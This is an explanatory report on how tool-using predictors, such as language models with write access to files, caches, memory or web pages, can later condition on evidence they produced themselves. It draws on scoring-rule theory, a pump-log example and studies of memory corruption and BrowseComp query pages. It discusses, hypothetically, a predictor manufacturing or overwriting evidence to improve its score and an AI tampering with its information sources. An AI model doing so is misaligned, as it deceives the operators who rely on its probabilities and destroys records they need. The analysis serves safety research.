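# Tool calls that alter the evidence a predictor will later condition on

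## Predictors, scores and tools that can write

A predictor is a system that answers a question with a probability, which someone later scores against what turned out to be true. A weather service is a predictor, and so is a language model when a user asks it how likely some claim is. Language models now often call tools before they answer, for example to search the web, query a database, run code or open a file. Some of these tools only return information, while others can also write data. A store is anything that one call can write to and a later call can read, such as a database, a cache or a file, and a record is an item read from a store.

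Suppose an operator asks a model for the probability that a certain machine was broken last spring, and lets it use tools before answering. One call adds a line to a file, and a later call reads the file, where the line looks like any other evidence. How far should that line move the model's probability? If the model is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities, would writing such lines improve its score? The standard theory of prediction has clear answers for evidence that the forecaster finds, but it relies on assumptions that a tool with write access can break.

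### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule fixes how evidence should change a probability. It starts from a prior, P(h), the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence e arrives, and multiplies it by the likelihood P(e | h), the probability that e would turn up if h were true. Dividing by the overall probability of e gives the posterior, the probability of h once e is in hand:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e)

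It is often easier to work with odds. Write the rule once for h and once for its negation, divide one by the other, and P(e) drops out:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(e | h) / P(e | not h)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use the example of wet grass. Rain wets a lawn, but so may a sprinkler, so anyone who infers rain from a wet lawn has to weigh the other explanations. If it rains on one morning in five, the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4. If the lawn is wet on 90 per cent of rainy mornings and, because of the sprinkler, on 30 per cent of dry ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a wet lawn raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. If the sprinkler ran so often that the lawn was wet on 90 per cent of dry mornings too, the ratio would be 1, so wet grass would be no evidence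 of rain and the probability would stay at 0.2.

### Log loss and the best report

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the true outcome. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. (Some authors drop the minus sign and call the result a log score, for which higher is better.) LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. If the day stays dry, the loss is −ln 0.95, about 0.05 nats, and if it rains, the loss is −ln 0.05, about 3 nats. A forecaster who gave the true outcome zero probability gets an infinite loss, which *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) likens to the bankruptcy of a gambler who bet everything on the wrong result. According to the same article, one reason to prefer logarithms is that only the log score gives the same result for several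 independent events whether they are scored separately or together.

Suppose now that outcome x really has probability p(x) and the predictor reports q(x). The expected log loss is −Σ p(x) ln q(x). Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits it in two:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The first sum on the right is the Shannon entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the outcome is in itself and does not depend on the report q. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p, the extra expected loss from reporting q when p is right. *Proper local scoring rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) derives the same split for continuous quantities. If the chance of rain in Montreal were really 0.2, the entropy would be 0.50 nats and a report of 0.05 would have an expected loss of 0.64 nats, so the divergence would be 0.14 nats.

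The divergence is never negative, and the proof is short. For every positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q(x)/p(x), and sum over the outcomes with positive p(x):

−Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] = Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0

The last step holds because, over these outcomes, p sums to 1 and q sums to at most 1. Equality throughout requires q(x) = p(x) for every x, so the expected loss has a single minimum, at q = p. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. The Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), is also strictly proper, so the result doesn't depend on using the logarithm.

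For a predictor that has seen evidence e, the belief in question is the posterior P(x | e), which is therefore the unique best report for that e. Averaging over all the evidence that the predictor might meet gives the expected loss of its whole way of answering:

Σ P(e) { H[P(· | e)] + D[P(· | e) ‖ q(· | e)] }

Here H is the entropy and D the divergence. Reporting the posterior every time brings each D to zero, but no choice of report can reduce the entropies. A predictor can reduce them by gathering better evidence, which leaves less uncertainty on average. If it can also write, it can influence which e it will find. Strict propriety ranks the possible reports for given evidence, but does not rank the tool calls that produced that evidence.

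### What the proof takes for granted

In the proof, q varied while p stayed fixed. This is valid only if neither the outcome nor the evidence depends on the forecaster. As Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, McCarthy made part of this condition explicit in a 1956 paper: neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast may influence the predicted event. To show what goes wrong when the forecaster can influence the event, LawZero uses the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also wants to forecast Brazil's result. He can achieve an excellent log loss by predicting a defeat and then throwing the game.

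Forecasts that influence their own outcomes are called performative predictions. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) presents a model in which strictly proper scores fail to deter an expert from manipulating the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when predictions are performative, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. A correct forecast may not exist. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always keeps cases low. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

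In all these cases the forecast affects the outcome. A predictor with a tool that can write can also affect the evidence, even when it cannot affect the outcome. McCarthy's stipulation would not exclude this, because nobody has influenced the predicted event. But the posterior depends on the likelihood P(e | h), which now partly describes the predictor's own behaviour. A predictor that still uses the likelihood for untouched evidence will compute the wrong posterior, and a strictly proper score will not stop it from sincerely reporting that posterior.

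The proof also assumes that the evidence e had positive probability. Bayes' rule divides by P(e), and when P(e) is zero the numerator is zero too, so the posterior is undefined and any report is consistent with the rule. This is a technicality for ordinary evidence, because a sensible prior excludes very little, but it matters more when the evidence includes the predictor's own writing. If only the predictor can write to a file, and it is certain that it would never write a given line, then it assigns zero probability to finding that line there.

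### Seeing a value and setting it

Seeing wet grass through the window should raise someone's probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.43, but if they have just soaked the lawn with a hose, it should stay at 0.2. The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularised a notation that distinguishes the two cases. P(rain | wet) is the probability of rain on seeing wet grass, and P(rain | do(wet)) is the probability of rain on making the grass wet. In general, do(a) means setting a variable to the value a from outside, so that the value carries no information about the variable's usual causes. A causal model has an equation for each variable, which computes it from its causes and some random noise. The operation do(a) replaces one variable's equation with the constant a and leaves the other equations alone. The variable still has its usual effects, so the path beside the lawn is as slippery after the hose as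 after rain. Someone who forgets about the hose will still treat the wet grass as evidence of rain, and researchers who study sequence models call the corresponding error self-delusion.

### Why the question arose for Scientist AI

The distinction matters especially for Scientist AI, a design that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero have proposed as a safer alternative to AI agents. Its core is a predictor trained towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed body of data. If the design works, the predictor has no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require a training objective that is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else, because if several answers were equally good, a hidden goal could determine which one the predictor gives. They also require the predictor to be stateless,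 meaning that its output depends only on the current query and it keeps no writable memory between queries. They treat a released prediction as an intervention. Adding do(…) for such a prediction to a query may change the probabilities of later events but must not change those of earlier events.

The predictor sits inside a scaffold, ordinary code that people can inspect, which calls the predictor and possibly other tools and decides which answers to release. If one of those tools writes to a database and the scaffold copies the database's contents into the next query, the system has a memory even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent. In discussing the design of experiments, they also warn of an AI that tampers with its sources of information. When a scaffold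 passes database records back to a stateless predictor, the predictor needs the right posterior for them, as for any other input, and the safety argument requires that posterior to be unique.

### The pump log

We can quantify the problem with a small invented example. A waterworks wants to know whether pump 7 was faulty on 1 March. That day has passed, so no tool call can change whether the pump was faulty, and the footballer's trick is not available. The prior probability of a fault is 0.5.

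Before it answers, the predictor can consult a sensor archive and a maintenance log. The archive returns "faulty" or "sound" and is right with probability 0.8, whether the pump is faulty or sound. It is read-only, and repeating the query returns the same result. The log is either empty or holds one inspector's entry, "faulty" or "sound", which is right with probability 0.9. Inspectors visit on a fixed schedule, so whether there is an entry is no evidence about the pump's condition. Given the pump's true condition, the inspector's errors and the archive's errors are independent.

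The log is a text file that the predictor can read, add lines to, or overwrite, including an inspector's entries. The predictor's lines have the same form as an inspector's, and a later read returns whatever the file then contains. At the end, the predictor reports a probability r that pump 7 was faulty. The workshop then takes the pump apart and determines whether it was faulty, without consulting the log. The workshop is the resolver, the source from which the scorer takes the true outcome. The loss is −ln r if the pump was faulty and −ln(1 − r) if it was sound.

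## How a tool call changes what is read later, and what has been measured

A tool call produces later evidence in five steps. The predictor issues a call, the call writes something, a store keeps it, a later call retrieves it, and the scaffold puts the retrieved text into the context. The context is the text from which a language model computes its next output. In the pump example, suppose the archive returns "faulty" and the predictor notes this by adding the line "faulty" to the maintenance log. A later read of the log returns that line, and the scaffold places it in the context next to the archive's result.

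The predictor's line is a copy of the archive's, so it always agrees with the archive and is wrong one time in five, even though the context now seems to hold two sources. An inspector's entry would be wrong one time in ten and, because its errors are independent of the archive's, would agree with the archive 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Both kinds of line have the same form, so the file does not preserve their provenance, which is the information about who or what produced a record and from which sources. Stores differ in what they receive, whether anyone meant to write it, and the step at which provenance is lost.

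### Four kinds of store

Models usually write to files and databases deliberately, calling a tool to save a line or a row. The entry may hold a copied fact, the result of a calculation or a guess, all in the same format. If that format has no place for an author or a source, as in the pump log, this information is lost when the entry is written. Even when a database table has columns for both, the information is lost at retrieval if a query selects only the content column.

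Caches and logs fill up as a side effect of other work, such as running a search. A cache keeps the result of a call so the call need not run again, and a log records what a system did. When a model repeats a search, the cache returns the stored copy, and unless the tool labels the copy as old, it looks like a fresh result that confirms the earlier one. Execution logs omit other information. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe an agent whose software appends one line to a file after almost every training task. The line includes the task's text, whether the attempt succeeded and which of four ways of using past experience the agent chose. It leaves out the guidance the agent was following. It also has no date, so when the software reloads the file, it can recover only the order of the lines.

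An agent's long-term memory consists of short records that a model writes after a conversation or task, so that later sessions need not reread the original. The model writes these records deliberately, but any distortion in them is usually unintended. Compression loses provenance, because one sentence may combine remarks from several conversations and cite only some of them. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give an example from a collection of test conversations. A character named Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her social network as supportive. The stored memory describes her as actively building the academy with her network's support. A model that reads only the memory cannot tell that the academy was still a plan.

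Public web pages are the store that an operator controls least. An agent can write to them on purpose, by posting a comment or editing a wiki, but it can also create a page unintentionally by searching. That page bears the website's name, so a later reader has little reason to suspect that an agent's query produced it.

### The BrowseComp query pages

This happened on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic published a blog post in March 2026 about how its model Claude Opus 4.6 performed on the benchmark, and *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, discusses one of the post's findings. Some commercial websites automatically create a public page for a visitor's search. The page stays online, its address contains words from the query, and search engines can index it. Agents working on BrowseComp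 questions sent queries to such sites, and agents in later runs could find the resulting pages.

This case includes all five steps of the loop, although no agent set out to write anything. An agent called a search tool, the website's software wrote a page, and the web stored it. A later agent's search retrieved the page, and its address and text entered that agent's context. According to the commentary, such a page can contain an earlier agent's hypothesis, or the way that agent broke the question into parts, even if it doesn't contain the answer to a benchmark question. Suppose a question asks for a person who meets five conditions, and an agent searches for a particular name together with two of them. A later agent may then find a page that lists the name beside those two conditions, although only the earlier agent's guess connects them.

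One agent correctly concluded that several agents had already searched for the same puzzle and left cached queries on commercial sites, and that these pages were not real matches. It had to infer this because the pages didn't identify their origin. An agent that finds such traces may also infer that it is taking a test, which could mislead it in another way.

The commentary compares the process to stigmergy, the coordination of animals through traces in a shared environment, as when ants follow and reinforce each other's scent trails. According to the commentary, the traces should accumulate, since each evaluation run can add pages. They should also cluster, because a question's wording limits the sensible ways to search for its answer, so different agents will tend to produce similar queries. Both predictions are plausible, but *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* reports no measurement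 of either, or of any effect on accuracy. It reports Anthropic's finding that blocking particular addresses was insufficient, and suggests running searches in an environment that cannot write to the public web.

Anthropic also corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 that month. According to the 6 March changelog entry in the model's *System Card* (2026), the best single-agent score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent after an improved detection method flagged three more answers. The multi-agent score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The method flagged eleven of the multi-agent answers, but eight were still correct when Anthropic reran the problems with the leaks removed. The changelog attributes the corrections to "unintended solutions" and does not mention the query pages, so the drop of a quarter of a point is not an estimate of the harm those pages did.

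### How unsupported records get into memory

Researchers have measured long-term memory, starting with how records are written. Liu and Zhao collected 400 unedited memory records that two memory-writing systems produced from LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium, two long-conversation benchmarks. Their auditing method, DerivAudit, checks whether the preceding conversations support a record's full meaning. It splits the record into all the claims, relations and qualifications that must hold. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the new job and the causal link between them. Two separate model assessments labelled each part, and a blinded adjudication settled disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96 per cent of the labels in a sample.

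Liu and Zhao audited every record twice. They first considered only the passages that the writer had cited, and found that 42.5 per cent of the LoCoMo records and 51 per cent of the HaluMem records lacked sufficient support. They then added up to twelve passages that a keyword search had found in the earlier conversations. They did not count previously written memories as independent evidence for claims derived from the same history, which excludes the kind of circular support that the predictor's own line would give in the pump log. The wider search found support for about 60 per cent of the records whose citations had been insufficient, so most of the apparent failures were failures of citation. Between 17 and 21 per cent of all the records remained unsupported, though the search may have missed support for some of them.

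Many memory systems check a record before they store it, but in tests by Liu and Zhao, such checks admitted most of the unsupported records. Three models (Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) judged the 391 records with settled labels, of which 78 were unsupported or contradicted. They admitted between 59 and 90 per cent of these, depending on the model and the method of checking. More history helped all three models keep valid records whose citations were incomplete, but it also led two of them to admit more unsupported ones. Gemma's rate rose from 67 to 77 per cent and Llama's from 83 to 90 per cent.

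A controlled test suggests why more history can backfire. Liu and Zhao built invalid memories in which earlier passages made each part plausible, but nothing supported the relation between the parts. The models accepted 65 to 88 per cent of these memories, but only 0 to 10 per cent when the researchers replaced those passages with irrelevant ones. Stricter checking also reduced acceptance of valid memories, which fell from 93 to 3 per cent when Gemma had to verify four additional details, all of them true.

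Records can also degrade after they are stored, because many systems periodically rewrite and merge them. Over four rounds of rewriting, the share of records in which an event's status had changed, for example from planned to completed, rose from 16 to 78 per cent with Gemma and from 12 to 93 per cent with Qwen. These figures only describe a trend, since the settings and the set of records also varied between rounds.

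Liu and Zhao also tested directly whether a bad record harms a later answer. They gave a model a question that depended on one memory and supplied the correct memory, a distorted version or no memory, keeping the rest of the context fixed. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model, and omitting the memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. Because only the memory changed, this is causal evidence of harm to accuracy. But it applies to questions that cannot be answered without the memory, and it does not show how often such cases arise in a working system. The probes also did not feed the wrong answers back into the store.

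### What happens when the answers go back in

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran that closed loop in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. Their main experiment used invented figures for invented companies, so no model could know the true value from training. The store began with ten records about one company. In the most heavily studied condition, one record gave the true figure and nine gave a version with a single digit changed. At each step, the program drew eight records at random, asked the model an ordinary question about the figure, and added the model's answer to the store as a new record. The prompt did not warn of errors. After 150 steps the store held 160 records, and the researchers counted how many were false.

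They describe each model by what they call its copy function, γ(φ), the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the records in front of it are false. Suppose that a store has n records, of which a share f is false, and that the next answer is false with probability g, the average of γ over the possible draws. The store expects nf + g false records out of n + 1 after the write, so the expected change in the false share is

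(nf + g)/(n + 1) − f = (g − f)/(n + 1)

The false share should therefore drift upwards when the model's error rate is above it and downwards when the error rate is below it. Four of the five models in the experiment had error rates below the false share of a store that was 90 per cent false, so their stores should have improved on average.

Most of them did not. Over 44 runs for each of the five models, the share of runs that ended with a mostly false store ranged from 68 per cent for Gemma 3 27B to 100 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Chen and colleagues call such a store captured. Few runs ended in between. Only 3.6 per cent finished with a false share between about 0.31 and 0.51, where an even spread would have put 20.6 per cent. The others either recovered or ended in capture, often close to the maximum of 159 false records in 160. (The software never deleted anything, so the one true record from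 the start always remained.)

A small initial difference can precede very different results, as in two runs of Gemma 3 27B where seven of the first eight records were false. In one run, the model still gave the true figure in its first answer and went on to give it in 148 of 150 steps. In the other, it repeated the false figure and wrote it 146 times. The runs were about different invented companies, so they were not exact repeats, but the mix of true and false records does not explain why the first answers differed.

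The split depends on how copying responds to the store. When the researchers replaced the model with a biased coin that ignored the records, many runs ended in the middle range (113 of 300 with one setting of the coin). When they used random draws from each model's copy function, the simulation came close to the observed results, with a capture rate of 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B against the observed 0.68. A copy function measured on only three companies had predicted 0.09, so the curve needs a lot of data to be useful. Chen and colleagues cannot explain why the first few steps matter so much. They first attributed it to the growth of the store, since each new record shifts the false share less as the store gets larger. But they later calculated that the remaining writes could still move the share to either extreme until step 49, whereas the direction of change at step 2 already predicted the outcome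 in 12 of 15 runs.

Prior knowledge offers some protection. In another experiment, the researchers used 36 facts about capital cities from the public database Wikidata and planted another real capital as the false answer. When every record in view was false, models repeated the falsehood 71 per cent of the time in the third of cases where they were least likely to know the answer unaided, and 41 per cent in the third where they were most likely to. Larger models were not safer. In a test of several larger models, 85 per cent of runs ended in capture, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded, was captured in all 20 of its runs. Chen and colleagues had predicted a rate below half.

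For one model, even runs that began with only one false record among ten ended in capture half the time. Where the majority of the store was already false, a filter that admitted only answers agreeing with that majority raised the false share to about 0.99 for every model. True records from outside helped, mainly when they arrived early. In a comparison with 15 runs per arm, adding fifteen such records at the start lowered the capture rate from 47 to 20 per cent, while adding them at the end lowered it only to 40 per cent.

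### What a falling score measures

As a store fills with false records, the model's accuracy falls. Chen and colleagues argue that the true records remain available to the model, but it draws on them inconsistently. They built stores with a fixed share of false records and asked each question eight times, with a new random draw each time. When 90 per cent of the records were false, four models gave the true answer on a single attempt between 12.5 and 23 per cent of the time, but at least one of the eight attempts was right for between 62.5 and 75 per cent of questions. Averaged over stores that were at least half false, the gap between the two measures was 38 percentage points.

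This is a useful warning against reading a lower score as a lost ability, but it doesn't help someone who wants a correct answer. The measure over eight attempts counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, and picking out that attempt requires already knowing the answer. For a user who asks once, accuracy has fallen. Because the experimenters set the share of false records themselves, we also know that those records caused the drop. The argument holds only if records in the store are never removed or overwritten. In the pump log, the predictor can overwrite an inspector's entry, and the information in it is then lost.

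Replacing random retrieval with a common search method that ranks records by similarity to the question reduced capture from 53 to 3 per cent of runs when one record in ten was false at the start, but raised it to 100 per cent when nine in ten were false. The capture rates that Chen and colleagues report are therefore specific to random retrieval, and the researchers do not claim to know how common such loops are in deployed systems.

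### Deleted rules and the traces they leave

Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a false record may not be enough when it has already influenced what an agent did. They distinguish trajectories, the records of an agent's actions and their results, from abstractions, the rules and summaries that a model infers from them. Suppose an agent has stored a mistaken rule that a shop's price filter hides cheap items. It stops using the filter, and every later trajectory shows a search without it. Deleting the rule leaves those trajectories in place, and a model that later looks for lessons in them may notice that the agent never uses the filter and write the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

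Their evidence that it occurs is correlational. They flagged a stored rule as harmful if test tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. They then traced each new rule's ancestors, the earlier rules that were in context when the agent produced the trajectories behind it. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. But a rule that agents retrieve mainly for difficult tasks would be flagged even if it did no harm, and so might its descendants. Wang and colleagues state that they did not check these aggregates against the underlying event logs, and they report no group sizes. It is possible that deleted rules return as new copies, but the data do not establish that this caused the pattern.

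The same paper has stronger evidence that stored rules can reduce success. In one comparison, agents used freshly written guidance for the current task and then either discarded it or stored it for later. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers updated the memory over ten rounds of 50 training tasks and tested the agents on separate tasks with the memory frozen.

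| Model | Tasks | Success when guidance was discarded | Success when it was stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance lowered average success over three runs in all four settings, but this doesn't show that reproduced errors were the reason. Old guidance may fit new tasks badly even when it contains no errors. A further test gives some support to this explanation. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 select good skills and added them to the memory as a permanent layer, success on WebShop fell from 56 to 44 per cent.

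They also tested false content on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 40 per cent of the tasks with correct written skills, 23 per cent with none and 20 per cent with deliberately wrong ones. Correct skills did considerably better than wrong ones, but the difference between wrong skills and none is about one task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding guidance does not completely remove its influence, which remains in the trajectories.

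### Whether any model wrote in order to cite

None of this work shows a model writing a record in order to cite it later. Chen and colleagues' program added every answer to the store automatically, and they describe the false answers as written in good faith from what the model had read. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a fixed procedure stored each attempt. The memory systems that Liu and Zhao audited were built to write memories, and on BrowseComp the websites created the pages. A test of strategic writing would have to let the model decide whether to write and reward it for answers that the record made easier to support. The three experimental papers scored answers as right or wrong, or tasks as completed or failed, and did not score a predictor's reported probabilities. They show that self-written records can lower accuracy without any such motive, but they did not test what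 a predictor would do if writing improved its score.

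## Telling gathered evidence from manufactured evidence

A self-written record can mislead a predictor whether or not the predictor meant it to, so a useful test should not depend on motive. A record passes if it would have tended to differ had the true answer been different, for reasons independent of the predictor's own beliefs. An inspector's entry in the pump log passes because an inspector who visited a sound pump would probably have written "sound", while a line the predictor makes up fails because it could track the true answer only through the predictor's beliefs.

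The condition about the path is needed for copies, such as the line in which the predictor repeats the archive's "faulty". If the pump had been sound, the archive would probably have returned "sound" and the predictor would have copied that instead. So the line tends to vary with the truth, but only through a belief the predictor already holds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* applies similar reasoning to a handwritten estimate. A curious person lists the distinguishing signs of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and then writes at the bottom of the page that there is an 85 per cent chance that the diamond is in box B. The estimate is evidence about the boxes because different signs would have led to a different number. But it is evidence only for someone who has not already taken the signs into account, so the person who wrote it learns nothing by rereading it.

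### The formal test

Let Y be the true answer, H everything the writer knows when it makes a call, c the call, and R the record that a later read returns. The mutual information between Y and R measures how much the record is expected to reduce uncertainty about the answer:

I(Y; R | H, do(c)) = Σ P(r | H, do(c)) D[P(Y | r, H, do(c)) ‖ P(Y | H, do(c))]

The sum runs over the possible records r, and D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here of the belief before reading from the belief after it. The result is zero exactly when no record that could turn up would change the probability of any answer. Three kinds of call can now be defined:

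- A call gathers evidence if I(Y; R | H, do(c)) is positive.
- A call manufactures evidence if I(Y; R | H, do(c)) is zero, although a reader who took R for an ordinary record would change its probability for Y.
- A call destroys evidence if it removes or overwrites a record that would have told a later reader something about Y that the reader does not otherwise know.

These definitions were constructed for this report and are not standard. They combine Yudkowsky's causal view of evidence with Shannon's measure of information and Pearl's do-notation. They also draw on *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), which distinguishes learning facts about the environment from steering what one will learn.

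Conditioning on H excludes the path through the predictor's beliefs. For someone who knows nothing else, the copied line provides 0.193 nats of information about the fault, the same as the archive's result. H already includes that result, so the copied line adds nothing given H. An inspector's entry that the predictor has not yet read still adds 0.248 nats, because the inspector's errors are independent of the archive's.

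The formula uses do(c) because the choice of a call can itself reveal information. Someone who sees the predictor write "faulty" may infer that the archive returned "faulty". Setting the call from outside removes this inference, so the formula measures only what the record adds. This changes little for a writer that knows all of H, but it matters when a reader who knows less applies the formula.

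A record can carry no information without being manufactured. A log line about a staff lunch carries no information about the pump, and no reader would change its prediction after seeing it, whereas the copied line would move a reader who mistook it for an inspector's entry from 0.8 to 0.97. A single call can also both manufacture and destroy evidence. If the predictor overwrites an inspector's unread entry with "faulty", it manufactures one record and destroys another that was worth 0.248 nats.

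### Good's theorem

The case for gathering evidence rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, a decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the option whose utility (a numerical measure of how good a result is) is highest in expectation never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

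*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), a paper on decisions when thinking uses resources, gives an example. An investor can buy a bond worth 1, or a stock worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise. The stock's expected utility is 2/3, so an uninformed investor buys the bond. An investor who first learns how the stock will do buys it only if it will be worth 3, for an expected utility of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3, so the information is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

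The general proof compares the two sides of an inequality, where U(a, y) is the utility of act a when the answer is y:

Σ P(e) max_a Σ P(y | e) U(a, y) ≥ max_a Σ P(y) U(a, y)

The decision maker picks a single act on the right-hand side, and an act for each possible observation e on the left. Choosing the best act for each observation cannot be worse, because she could pick the same act every time and get the right-hand value. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that may set a separate tax regime for each state, and so can do at least as well as with a single national one.

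A predictor's act is its report, and its utility is the negative of its loss. Under log loss, the expected reduction in loss from an observation equals the observation's mutual information with the answer. Before any call, the best report on the pump is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.693 nats. Consulting the archive reduces the expected loss to 0.500 nats, and an inspector's entry, if there is one, reduces it further to 0.252.

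The theorem assumes that the observation does not affect any event on which the success of an available act depends, as Ahmed and Salow put it. Under this assumption, averaging P(y | e) over the observations gives the same P(y) that appears on the right of the inequality. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further conditions, including that the information costs nothing and that the agent's choices remain consistent over time. They also cite a 1971 result by Hirshleifer, in which one person acquiring information can leave everyone worse off because of how others respond.

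Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography but can first read a free, accurate summary that names the villain and so spoils the novel. Schwarz attributes part of the problem to the reader learning both who the villain is and that she now knows it. Similarly, a predictor that reads back its own log entry learns that the log contains "faulty" and, if it keeps track, that it wrote the word itself. The theorem applies to a predictor that conditions on both facts, but not to one that leaves out the second.

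Ahmed and Salow raise a more disputed objection. A person glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions, and can tell where it points only to within one position. If it points to 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she thinks even is more likely, and wherever the hand points she will favour the wrong parity in the same way. If bets on odd and even each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, she would buy neither before looking, but after looking she would buy the losing one. The proof fails here because the possible observations overlap and she can't tell which one she has made. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute this account of perception. Text returned by a tool is easier to identify than the position of a clock hand, so the objection has less force for a predictor whose only difficulty is knowing where the text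 came from.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Another result limits what anyone can achieve by choosing which evidence to look at. Split the probability of h according to whether evidence e turns up:

P(h) = P(h | e) P(e) + P(h | not e) P(not e)

The right-hand side is the average posterior, so the average posterior equals the prior. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court took both fear and calm in the accused as proof of guilt. If fear raised the probability of guilt, calm would have to lower it.

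After the archive has returned "faulty", the predictor gives the fault a probability of 0.8. An inspector's entry that it has not yet read has a 0.74 probability of being "faulty", which would raise this to 0.973, and a 0.26 probability of being "sound", which would lower it to 0.308. The average is again 0.8. When the predictor knows it wrote a line itself, only one result is possible, so P(e) is 1 and the equation reduces to P(h) = P(h | e). The predictor therefore cannot expect that line to move its belief in any direction.

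Gathered evidence still tends to move beliefs towards the truth. If the pump was faulty, a predictor that starts at 0.5 and consults the archive ends up at 0.8 four times in five and at 0.2 otherwise, an average of 0.68. If the pump was sound, the average is 0.32. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives a similar example, in which the probability of a true hypothesis rises on average from 0.5 to 0.6. Only someone who does not know whether the pump was faulty would expect no change on average, because they would give 0.68 and 0.32 equal weight.

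Good's theorem, that looking cannot lower expected utility, follows from conservation and convexity. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), the expected utility of acting optimally on a belief q is always a convex function G(q), meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. By conservation, the average posterior is the prior, so the average of G over the posteriors is at least G at the prior.

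A predictable shift is therefore a sign that a reader has misjudged a record. A reader at 0.8 that mistakes the predictor's copied line for an inspector's entry is certain to move up to 0.973. But an average over many pumps would hide this error, so an unchanged average does not prove that a record came from the world. If the predictor copies every archive result, half of such readers end at 0.973 and half at 0.027, and the average stays at 0.5. The average also stays at 0.5 if the predictor tosses a coin and writes down "faulty" or "sound" accordingly.

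Armstrong and colleagues make this distinction for agents that learn what their reward is. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average of what it learns, and uninfluenceable if what it learns depends only on facts about the environment. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opposite reward. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

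### Experiments, notes and cached calculations

Some calls change the world and still gather evidence. Suppose the predictor can start pump 7 remotely, run it at full load and record whether a vibration alarm goes off. The run wears the bearings and adds a row to a database, but it is still informative if a pump that was faulty in March is more likely to set off the alarm. The predictor sets the load, and the pump determines the reading. If the predictor instead writes a line in the log, it chooses the content, so the record no longer depends on the pump.

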